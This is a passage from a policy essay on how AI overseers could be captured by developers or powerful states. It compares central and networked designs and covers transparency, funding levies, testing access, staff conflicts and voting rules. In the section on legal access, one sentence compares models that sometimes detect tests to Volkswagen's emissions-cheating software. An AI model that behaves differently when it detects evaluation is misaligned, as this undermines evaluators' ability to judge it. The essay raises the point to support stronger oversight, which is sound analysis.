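*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, is the best-known account of how public attention affects business power. It examines the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed, because the subject was technical and few voters followed it. Politicians relied on managers' expertise and often left the details to informal groups in which business was well represented. But many voters cared about executive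 pay, so politicians could gain or lose votes over it, and managers gained less from their expertise.

This fits Dür and colleagues' finding that business did better on EU issues that caused little conflict. But business success on such an issue isn't always capture, since some issues may cause little conflict because the outcome harms few people.

In a 2013 thesis, *Public Salience and International Financial Regulation*, Stefano Pagliari found a similar pattern in the international regulation of hedge funds, credit rating agencies and privately traded derivatives. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators had mostly left these to market discipline and industry codes. Public anger in the United States and Europe then gave elected politicians a reason to step in, and governments moved towards binding rules. In 2009, G20 leaders agreed that standard derivatives should go through central clearing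 houses by the end of 2012.

Many countries missed that deadline, and banks regained some ground as attention faded. A 2010 American law made banks move certain derivatives out of their government-insured units. In 2013 the New York Times reported that Citigroup's suggestions appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a bill to weaken this rule. Congress passed very similar language in December 2014 in a huge spending bill. But central clearing survived, so a burst of attention can have lasting effects if governments pass laws quickly enough.

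### One place to watch

The case for a central body is that public attention is scarce. With a central body, a reporter or campaigner who can follow only one institution would have one agenda, one register of meetings and one group of senior officials to watch. Prominent appointments are also easy to notice. Four civil society groups complained of a conflict of interest when the European Commission chose a Special Envoy for Industrial AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026).

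Central records also make it possible to count officials' meetings with interest groups. LobbyControl cites a count by the news service Table.Media, which found that companies and business associations accounted for 69% of meetings with commissioners' personal staff in 2025. The share of non-governmental organizations had fallen to 16%, from 22% under the previous Commission. Getting the same figures for 27 national governments would require combining very different records, where they exist at all.

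### Many places to look from

The case for a network is that a central secretariat can keep secrets more easily than many governments can. National parliaments can summon their own regulators, courts can order those regulators to hand over files, and freedom of information laws let outsiders request documents. UN agencies generally have immunity from national courts, and national information laws don't apply to them. Some international organizations have adopted disclosure policies, and the World Bank's includes an appeals board. But an organization can weaken its own policy.

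In a dispute over EU legislation on child sexual abuse, the Commission refused to release documents about Thorn, an organization with products to promote and views on the proposed law. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request* notes that national authorities had since released the same documents under their own information laws. The public could obtain a central AI body's papers in a similar way if the body sent them to member governments that have such laws.

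Culpepper's mechanism also depends on politicians who fear voters. In a democracy, a national overseer answers directly to such politicians, but public anger at a central body would have to work through the member governments, many of which would have other priorities.

Public scrutiny of both central and scattered bodies depends on watchdogs' budgets and what the law lets them see. A central body is easier to watch only if it keeps public records and has reporters nearby who understand AI. About 15 years passed before newspapers exposed the seabed authority's alleged favors to a mining company.

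A network is easier to expose only if its members have a free press and information laws that outsiders can use. Kenya and Canada both belong to the network of AI safety institutes, but Kenya lets only citizens request documents, and Canada lets only citizens and people and companies in the country do so. A campaign group in Brussels would need a local partner in each. Somebody would also have to connect what reporters found in different countries. More than 100 news organizations did this with the Panama Papers in 2016, but they all worked from one leak.

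### What outsiders can find out in Brussels

The EU gives outsiders better tools for scrutiny than most international organizations do, so its record is a fairly favorable test of the argument that the public can watch one central body more effectively than several scattered ones. Even these tools have large gaps, because the transparency register is voluntary and its staff can't fine anyone for false figures. LobbyControl found that the European Biogas Association had declared a lobbying budget of less than €100,000 while also reporting 12 full-time lobbyists and €156,000 in payments to outside firms.

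The register still helped people catch mistakes. The 2025 complaint by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory led nine companies and associations, including Nestlé, to correct figures that were too low. Nestlé added €850,000. The two groups also run a database that has collected the register's figures daily since 2012, because the official site doesn't keep past figures in the same way. A central register therefore depends on outsiders to fund checks, and there is so much lobbying in Brussels that two campaign groups can check only part of the register.

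Some meetings also fall outside the Commission's usual transparency rules, including the "reality checks", workshops where mostly company representatives advised the Commission on the Digital Omnibus. The Commission relies on an exemption for meetings where it asks for specific facts or expertise.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the European Commission's "reality check" consultations. In *How the European Commission ensures that 'reality check' consultations meet transparency requirements* (Anjinho, 2026), she asked how the Commission distinguishes a request for facts from a consultation on policy, and requested lists of participants. In a separate case, according to the campaign group ClientEarth, the Ombudsman criticized such meetings for giving too much weight to big lobbies.

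The Ombudsman can be slow to get results. In April 2023 a non-governmental organization asked for trade officials' documents about the proposed AI Act. According to the European Ombudsman (2024), the Commission found 14, withheld two and released only parts of two others, arguing that disclosure could harm international relations. The Commission agreed to wider access only after the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2024, citing "the passage of time" for the change. Negotiators had settled the law's main terms two months before the inquiry began.

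### Who brings evidence to AI consultations

A public consultation gives outsiders a more direct way to influence an overseer, but companies could use it to overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 consultations on AI run by ten US federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments, then removed duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, leaving 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared different kinds of commenter, controlling for comment length.

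Companies cited less evidence than any other type of organization. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as companies did, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Companies relied mostly on websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate.

Many commenters cited their own work, and 38 organizations made 55% of the self-citations. Only ten of the 38 were companies, and 13 were civil society groups. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of information capture through comments comes from a small set of organizations that keep introducing their own evidence, not from industry as a whole.

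This is decent evidence that companies don't dominate written comments by supplying more sources. It is much weaker evidence about their influence, because the study didn't measure whether comments changed any rule, and companies can also make their case in private meetings. Tran and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. The filtering also removed 8,327 short comments from individuals, so the study can't show whether agencies listen to the ordinary public.

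The researchers could do this work because the United States publishes most comments on one website, though they had to file information requests for another 146. A central AI body could run a single consultation for the whole world. This would be easier to study than ten national ones, but small groups might find it harder to stand out among so many comments.

### When investigating an overseer pays

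Outsiders investigate only if it is worth the effort. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) modeled this choice as a game with four kinds of player. Developers decide whether to build safely and regulators decide whether to enforce properly, both of which cost money. Commentators, such as journalists, either pay to investigate or guess whether a product is safe, and users decide whether to follow their advice. Players tend to copy strategies that earn others more. Commentators investigate developers in one version of the game and regulators in the other.

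Let c be the cost of an investigation, b the reputation a commentator gains from correct advice, w the reputation lost through wrong advice, p the chance that a guess is wrong, and y the share of users who follow advice. Investigating pays better than guessing when

y × p × (b + w) > c.

If everyone follows the advice and half of all guesses are wrong, the reputation at stake, b + w, must exceed twice the cost. In the model, when the reputation at stake was too low, honest reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

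When the press investigates developers, it can make them build safely even if regulators do nothing, so regulators in this version stop enforcing. When the press investigates regulators, all four groups keep behaving well under two further conditions. Regulators must gain more from the public's use of AI than enforcement costs them, and the penalty for an unsafe developer must be larger than the cost of building safely.

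Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models play the four roles. The simulated commentators again investigated when the reputational reward was high, but the simulated regulators mostly failed to enforce in both versions. This is weak evidence about real regulators, since the players were language models and each game lasted only one round.

Invented numbers show how the game's condition might apply to central bodies and networks, which the game itself doesn't compare. Suppose an investigation costs 3 units anywhere, everyone follows the advice and half of all guesses are wrong. If reporting on a central body puts 10 units of reputation at stake, investigating gains 5, which is more than it costs. A national overseer with a smaller audience might put only 4 units at stake, so investigating would gain 2 and nobody would do it. But if one country's information law reduced the cost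 there to 1, its journalists would investigate, and their findings could embarrass the other overseers too.

### Public concern and secret evaluations

Public concern about AI should raise the reward for investigating. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development.

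Culpepper's reasoning implies that developers should find it hard to win open fights against views this popular. But a poll measures general concern, and very few respondents will read about how long evaluators had to test a model. A developer can support independent standards in public while working to weaken them in the technical details.

Secrecy also makes investigating harder, and some secrecy is justified in frontier AI. A full evaluation might reveal a company's trade secrets, or explain how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack, so neither a central body nor a network could publish everything. A captured overseer could give the same reasons for hiding a lenient decision, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether those reasons were genuine. In the model, an investigation always reveals the truth, which is probably its least realistic assumption for frontier AI.

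The EU has already had this argument over X, a social media platform that must assess the risks its service creates. The Commission refused to release X's full risk report, arguing that release could undermine its investigation of the company and harm X's commercial interests (MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026)). On 7 May 2026, 20 months after the inquiry opened, the Ombudsman confirmed a finding of maladministration. The Commission had presumed the report should stay secret without examining its contents (Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*). The finding isn't binding, so the Commission could still refuse.

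A network might not be much more open than a central body. Governments often share sensitive results on condition that the recipient keeps them secret, and Britain's freedom of information law, among others, exempts material that a foreign state supplied in confidence. The most secretive member could then decide how much the public learns about joint tests. A network's advantage is that each institute can still publish its own conclusions, even if another stays silent.

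### Details settled away from the headlines

A prominent law or institution can draw public attention away from the committees that settle the details. The AI Act received years of press coverage, but the work on its technical standards is much harder to follow. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* reports a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory that the standards organizations don't have to name the people who work on the standards and don't publish minutes of their meetings.

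In November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in the European Commission's supervision of the standards process. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them and is working to involve more civil society groups. The Ombudsman urged the Commission to press the standards organizations for more openness, but the decision doesn't require anyone to publish names or minutes.

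A similar problem arose with the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The AI Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy they use to develop these models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) describes a complaint that the code allowed exemptions from this duty. The Ombudsman closed the case in October and encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives on energy data. The complaint came from a member of the European Parliament, who has staff and a public platform that most campaigners lack.

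Networks also have obscure committees. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a self-funded Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They have modeled it on the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, but unlike that body, it would not answer to a government regulator. It could affect testing more than the commitment the companies' leaders signed at the White House does.

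Joint guidance from the safety institutes may get even less scrutiny, because no single parliament or press corps is responsible for following it. A reporter who covers only the British institute could easily miss a weakness that began in an American draft.

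## Which designs lower the risk of capture under either arrangement?

Outsiders can follow only a few of an overseer's decisions, so an overseer also needs protections that work without outside scrutiny. Regulators of banks, drugs and nuclear power have tried most of the obvious ones, with mixed results. Nearly all of these protections would suit either a central body or the members of a network.

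### Fixed funding

A donor that can withdraw its money can influence how an overseer spends it, as earmarked gifts to the WHO have shown. A fixed levy removes most of that influence. For example, governments could charge every large developer a set share of its spending on computing power and pass the money to the overseer automatically.

A levy protects an overseer only if the payers can't take their fees elsewhere, so a network would need to pool the money. American banks already pay for much of their own supervision. The Office of Thrift Supervision, for example, relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, but a bank could change regulators by changing its type of license. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual, which supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue, collapsed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010.

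Companies can also gain influence when a levy comes up for renewal. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and the agency negotiates with them before Congress renews the fees every five years. In these talks, the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, though the agency disputed their data.

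The best evidence on paying inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to about half of nearly 500 plants. They paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the change in funding alone contributed.

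*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI in the United States. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, fund them through an industry fee and decide who audits whom. But the fee would be opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is weaker on this point. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If developers also chose their evaluators, they could still switch to a more lenient one the following year.

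### Access by legal right

A legal right to test models would stop a developer from punishing a critical institute by withholding the next model. In a letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies argued that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. The Massachusetts Senate voted in July 2026 to require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version has no such provision, and Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

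The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had a legal right to inspect nuclear sites in most countries for decades. In 1993 North Korea refused to let IAEA inspectors into two suspicious sites, and the agency could only report the refusal to the UN Security Council. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, using its right to reject individual inspectors. A legal right to inspect makes it harder for a government to refuse quietly, because the refusal becomes a public dispute, but the agency still can't force the government to let inspectors in.

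A company can also grant access to its product and still cheat on the tests. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Regulators had the authority to test the cars, but researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. AI models sometimes detect tests without anyone intending it, so evaluators need access to the model and its training records, and the freedom to design their own tests.

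An agency also can't make much use of legal access without enough staff. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined an American framework that would require CAISI, the government's testing center, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release a model if its evaluation was late. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could therefore lobby for a smaller CAISI budget. Making developers wait until the test is finished would solve this, but a captured overseer could then delay a favored company's competitor by working slowly.

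### Pay, waiting periods and shares

Better salaries and waiting periods are meant to weaken staff's hope of a future job at a developer. That hope affects decisions in some agencies. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher while at the agency, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill. A complete ban on such moves could therefore deprive an overseer of some of its most energetic staff.

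American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. A year is short compared with a career, and an informal promise of a job after the wait is hard to detect. A longer wait would discourage engineers from joining an AI overseer unless the overseer paid them while they waited. No public body is likely to match the salaries at leading AI companies.

Evaluators' shares in AI companies may be a bigger problem than the prospect of future jobs there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts hold equity in frontier AI companies. If an evaluator owned €2 million of a developer's shares and publishing a critical report lowered their price by 10%, the evaluator would lose €200,000, probably more than a year's salary. Requiring staff to sell such shares would remove the conflict, but it would also rule out some of the best candidates. The paper also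 recommends public registers of conflicts and limits on selling other services to an audited company, both common in financial auditing.

These rules do little to prevent an overseer's staff from sharing the same outlook, which need not come from industry. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a grave danger. An overseer that hired only from that movement could be independent of the developers and still have blind spots.

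### Nationality and terms of office

Limits on nationality and terms make it harder for a government to reward or punish officials. Renewable terms are risky because an official who wants reappointment has to please the governments that grant it. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member of the World Trade Organization's appeals body, citing decisions the member had taken part in. It later blocked all new appointments, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear appeals.

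Since 2010, judges at the European Court of Human Rights have been limited to a single nine-year term. The political scientist Øyvind Stiansen found that this reform made them more independent of their home governments. But a single term would not have kept the WTO's appeals body working, because filling its seats required consensus. An AI overseer would also need a rule that lets a majority fill vacancies or keeps members in office until their successors take over.

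The European Central Bank restricts roles by nationality more narrowly. Each large bank has its own supervisory team, whose leader usually comes from a different country than the bank and changes every few years. An AI overseer could copy this, but if Americans couldn't lead evaluations of American developers, the leader would have to be a foreigner whom the US government trusted with access to an unreleased model. That probably limits the job to citizens of a few allied countries, who may be open to American pressure anyway.

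### The IAEA Board of Governors

The IAEA's board is a useful model for dividing votes because the agency's founders had to satisfy rival powers that dominated a dangerous technology. The board has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board designates 13 of them, choosing the countries most advanced in nuclear technology overall and the most advanced in each region that would otherwise have no designated seat. The full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with places for every region. Each member has one vote, and no state has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, but the budget needs two-thirds.

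This arrangement keeps the leading states involved without letting any of them decide alone. It held up fairly well after the agency's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council in 2003 that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger were not authentic. The United States later opposed a third term for ElBaradei but found too little support, and the board approved it in 2005. José Bustani had lost his post as head of the chemical weapons agency in 2002, although members there also had equal votes. The board's rules explain only part of the difference, because ElBaradei was better known and the Iraq war had made other governments less willing to help the United States.

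Equal votes do not stop a powerful state from pressuring individual members. In September 2005 the board found by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions, that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. India, which was seeking a nuclear agreement with the United States, voted with the majority. Stephen Rademaker, a former American official, later said that the United States had coerced India's vote. Iran had hidden nuclear work for years, so the pressure did not clearly move the decision away from the agency's mandate, but similar pressure could also win votes for a bad decision.

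The largest gap in the International Atomic Energy Agency's authority is that the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only voluntarily. A similar exemption for the United States and China in AI oversight would exclude most frontier development from mandatory inspection.

A newer paper, Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, would let states veto basic standards but not technical enforcement. A government could then refuse a rule, but it couldn't use a veto to shield its own developer from a rule it had already accepted. The proposal would also add rotating seats and a right of appeal. Companies would help regulate access to high-risk models but could not define the risks alone, which would bring both their expertise and their interests into the process.

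### Separating rules, tests and judgment

If one office writes the rules, runs the tests and judges the results, a developer can capture the whole process by winning over that office. Laffont and Martimort's model supports dividing such work. Japan's nuclear regulator illustrates the risk of combining oversight with promotion of the industry. Until 2012 it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a commission appointed by parliament blamed the Fukushima disaster on collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

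Japan then created a separate authority, which in 2024 rejected a reactor restart application for the first time, because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor. Public anger after the accident probably helped make the regulator stricter, but a regulator inside the old ministry would have found it harder to refuse.

The main American AI bills would repeat part of the old Japanese arrangement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that all three would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Separate offices are less independent than they look if one official controls their budgets or staff move freely between them. Each split also adds some delay, because one office has to explain its work to the next.

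### A public-interest party with full access

In their 1991 article "Tripartism", the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a different check, adding a public-interest group as a third party to regulation. They thought regulation works best when the regulator and the firm cooperate, with the firm complying willingly and the regulator overlooking small mistakes. But the trust this requires also makes capture easier. To guard against this, the group would have access to all the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the same power as the regulator to sue the firm. Other groups could compete to replace it, so that it would not become complacent.

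If the group could go to court alone, a developer would have to capture both the overseer and the group. With a 20% risk of capture for each, the chance of both being captured would be 4% if the risks were independent, or about 8% if 30% of each risk came from a shared cause. The group would need public money. In the earlier lobbying example, a group with €1 million supplied 7.5% of the spending at a single forum. Adding €5 million from a levy would raise its share to 33%.

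Workplace safety is the closest real test, because unions often act as this third party. The economist David Weil found in 1991 that unionized American workplaces received more safety inspections and closer scrutiny than others. But workers can see a dangerous machine and have a strong reason to report it. A group overseeing AI would have to employ specialists, and its members might need security clearances that barred them from telling the public what they saw. A government could also appoint a friendly group, and a hostile group could use the courts to delay harmless products.

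### Evaluators who work inside companies

Several recent plans would put evaluators inside AI developers. The draft SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators who test models before a company uses them internally or releases them. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Amodei wants embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. Embedding evaluators would reduce information capture considerably, since they could notice problems that a company leaves out of its reports.

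Evidence from bank supervision gives some support for placing supervisors near the firms they oversee. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela studied banks whose American regulator had closed a nearby field office. Compared with similar banks, these banks then borrowed more and became more likely to fail. Local supervisors had apparently been restraining the banks, despite any friendships with the bankers.

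The record of examiners stationed inside banks is less reassuring. About 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. The bank had misled the examiners, but they had also failed to follow up on reports that it was exceeding its own risk limits. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that supervisors deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later released secret recordings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed denied that it had been too soft.

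The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant and moves them after seven years at most. This didn't prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid. Inspectors had known about acid deposits but hadn't realized how serious they were. The agency's headquarters had also let the plant run about six weeks longer than agency staff first wanted, partly to save the owner money, so the resident inspectors were only part of the problem.

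Embedded evaluators are most useful for collecting facts and less suitable as the only judges of them. An oversight body could rotate evaluators every two or three years and have a separate team, based outside the company, decide what their findings mean. Rotation would lose some knowledge, but models change so quickly that much of it would soon be out of date.

### Three designs compared

The safeguards can fit into very different structures. In the first column of the table, one agency writes the rules, tests models and licenses them. In the second, any member of a network can approve a model for all the others. In the third, several independent testers work under common rules. Any of them can send a model to a review board, which must then decide publicly whether to stop it.

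| | Single agency with all powers | Network with mutual recognition | Common rules, several testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and access | One legal right covers every developer, but nobody checks the agency's reading | Developers apply where testers see least | Testers check one another, unless they share a faulty test |
| Money and jobs | A levy is hard to escape, and one waiting period applies | Fees follow developers to lenient members, and job rules vary | A pooled levy pays every tester, but all recruit from the same few experts |
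| Shared outlook | One culture affects every decision | Cultures vary, but the friendliest one decides | Cultures vary, and one skeptic is enough to force a review |
| Pressure from a dominant state | It can threaten one head and one board | It can use its own regulator's approval | It must silence every tester or sway the review board |
| Blocking a rival | One captured agency can block it everywhere | Very difficult, since the rival can apply elsewhere | One tester can delay it, but only the board can stop it |
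| Delay | One queue | Shortest | Longest when testers disagree |
| Cost | One test for each model | One test for each model, but many offices | Several tests for each model |

A single agency remains most exposed to capture through pressure on its leaders. A network with mutual recognition is most exposed through its most lenient member, though certifying countries could narrow the gap. The third design is most exposed through its review board and the people who write the common rules.

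The earlier invented risks show how much depends on that board. With five testers and 30% of their risk shared, there was a 3% chance that all of them would be captured. If the board has the same 20% risk as a single agency, a dangerous model gets through with probability 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.2, or about 22%. That is slightly worse than the single agency, because a developer can succeed by capturing either all the testers or the board, but better than the 33% for the five-member network. If public disagreement among testers, single terms and a public-interest party cut the board's risk to 10%, the total falls to about 13%.

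This protection is expensive. At €5 million a test, five testers would cost €25 million for each model. If each wrongly objected to 10% of harmless models, independently of the others, 41% of those models would go to review. If each review took 60 days, the average delay across all harmless models would be about 25 days. Governments could limit the expense and delay by using this design only for the most capable models. They could also run the tests themselves, which the Institute for Security and Technology thinks could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers.

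Unlike with the competing private bodies that Ball proposes, a developer would not choose among these testers. Making the common rules a minimum would also help. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach within the United States, where states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If each country could likewise exceed the common rules, capturing the people who write them would not weaken every country's law.

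### Would powerful states agree to this?

The United States and China, whose consent matters most, would lose the most influence, so they have little reason to give up vetoes, favored posts or control over access. The WTO's experience also suggests that a powerful state can accept an independent body and later disable it.

Rivals sometimes accept limits on themselves to obtain the same limits on each other. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years and continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. Each side's inspectors worked for their own government, so they had little reason to adopt the outlook of the people they inspected.

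Those inspectors mainly checked what left the factory gates, whereas AI evaluators would need access to much more valuable secrets. Reciprocal inspection also works only while each side's fear of being cheated outweighs its resentment of being watched. A state that became confident of winning the AI race would have less reason to stay in the arrangement.

Washington and Beijing could accept fixed levies, waiting periods and rules on shares fairly easily, because these safeguards mostly restrict companies. Equal votes and limits on nationality would probably be harder to accept, because they restrict the governments themselves. A negotiated agreement would therefore probably protect an overseer better from developers than from the states where those developers are based.
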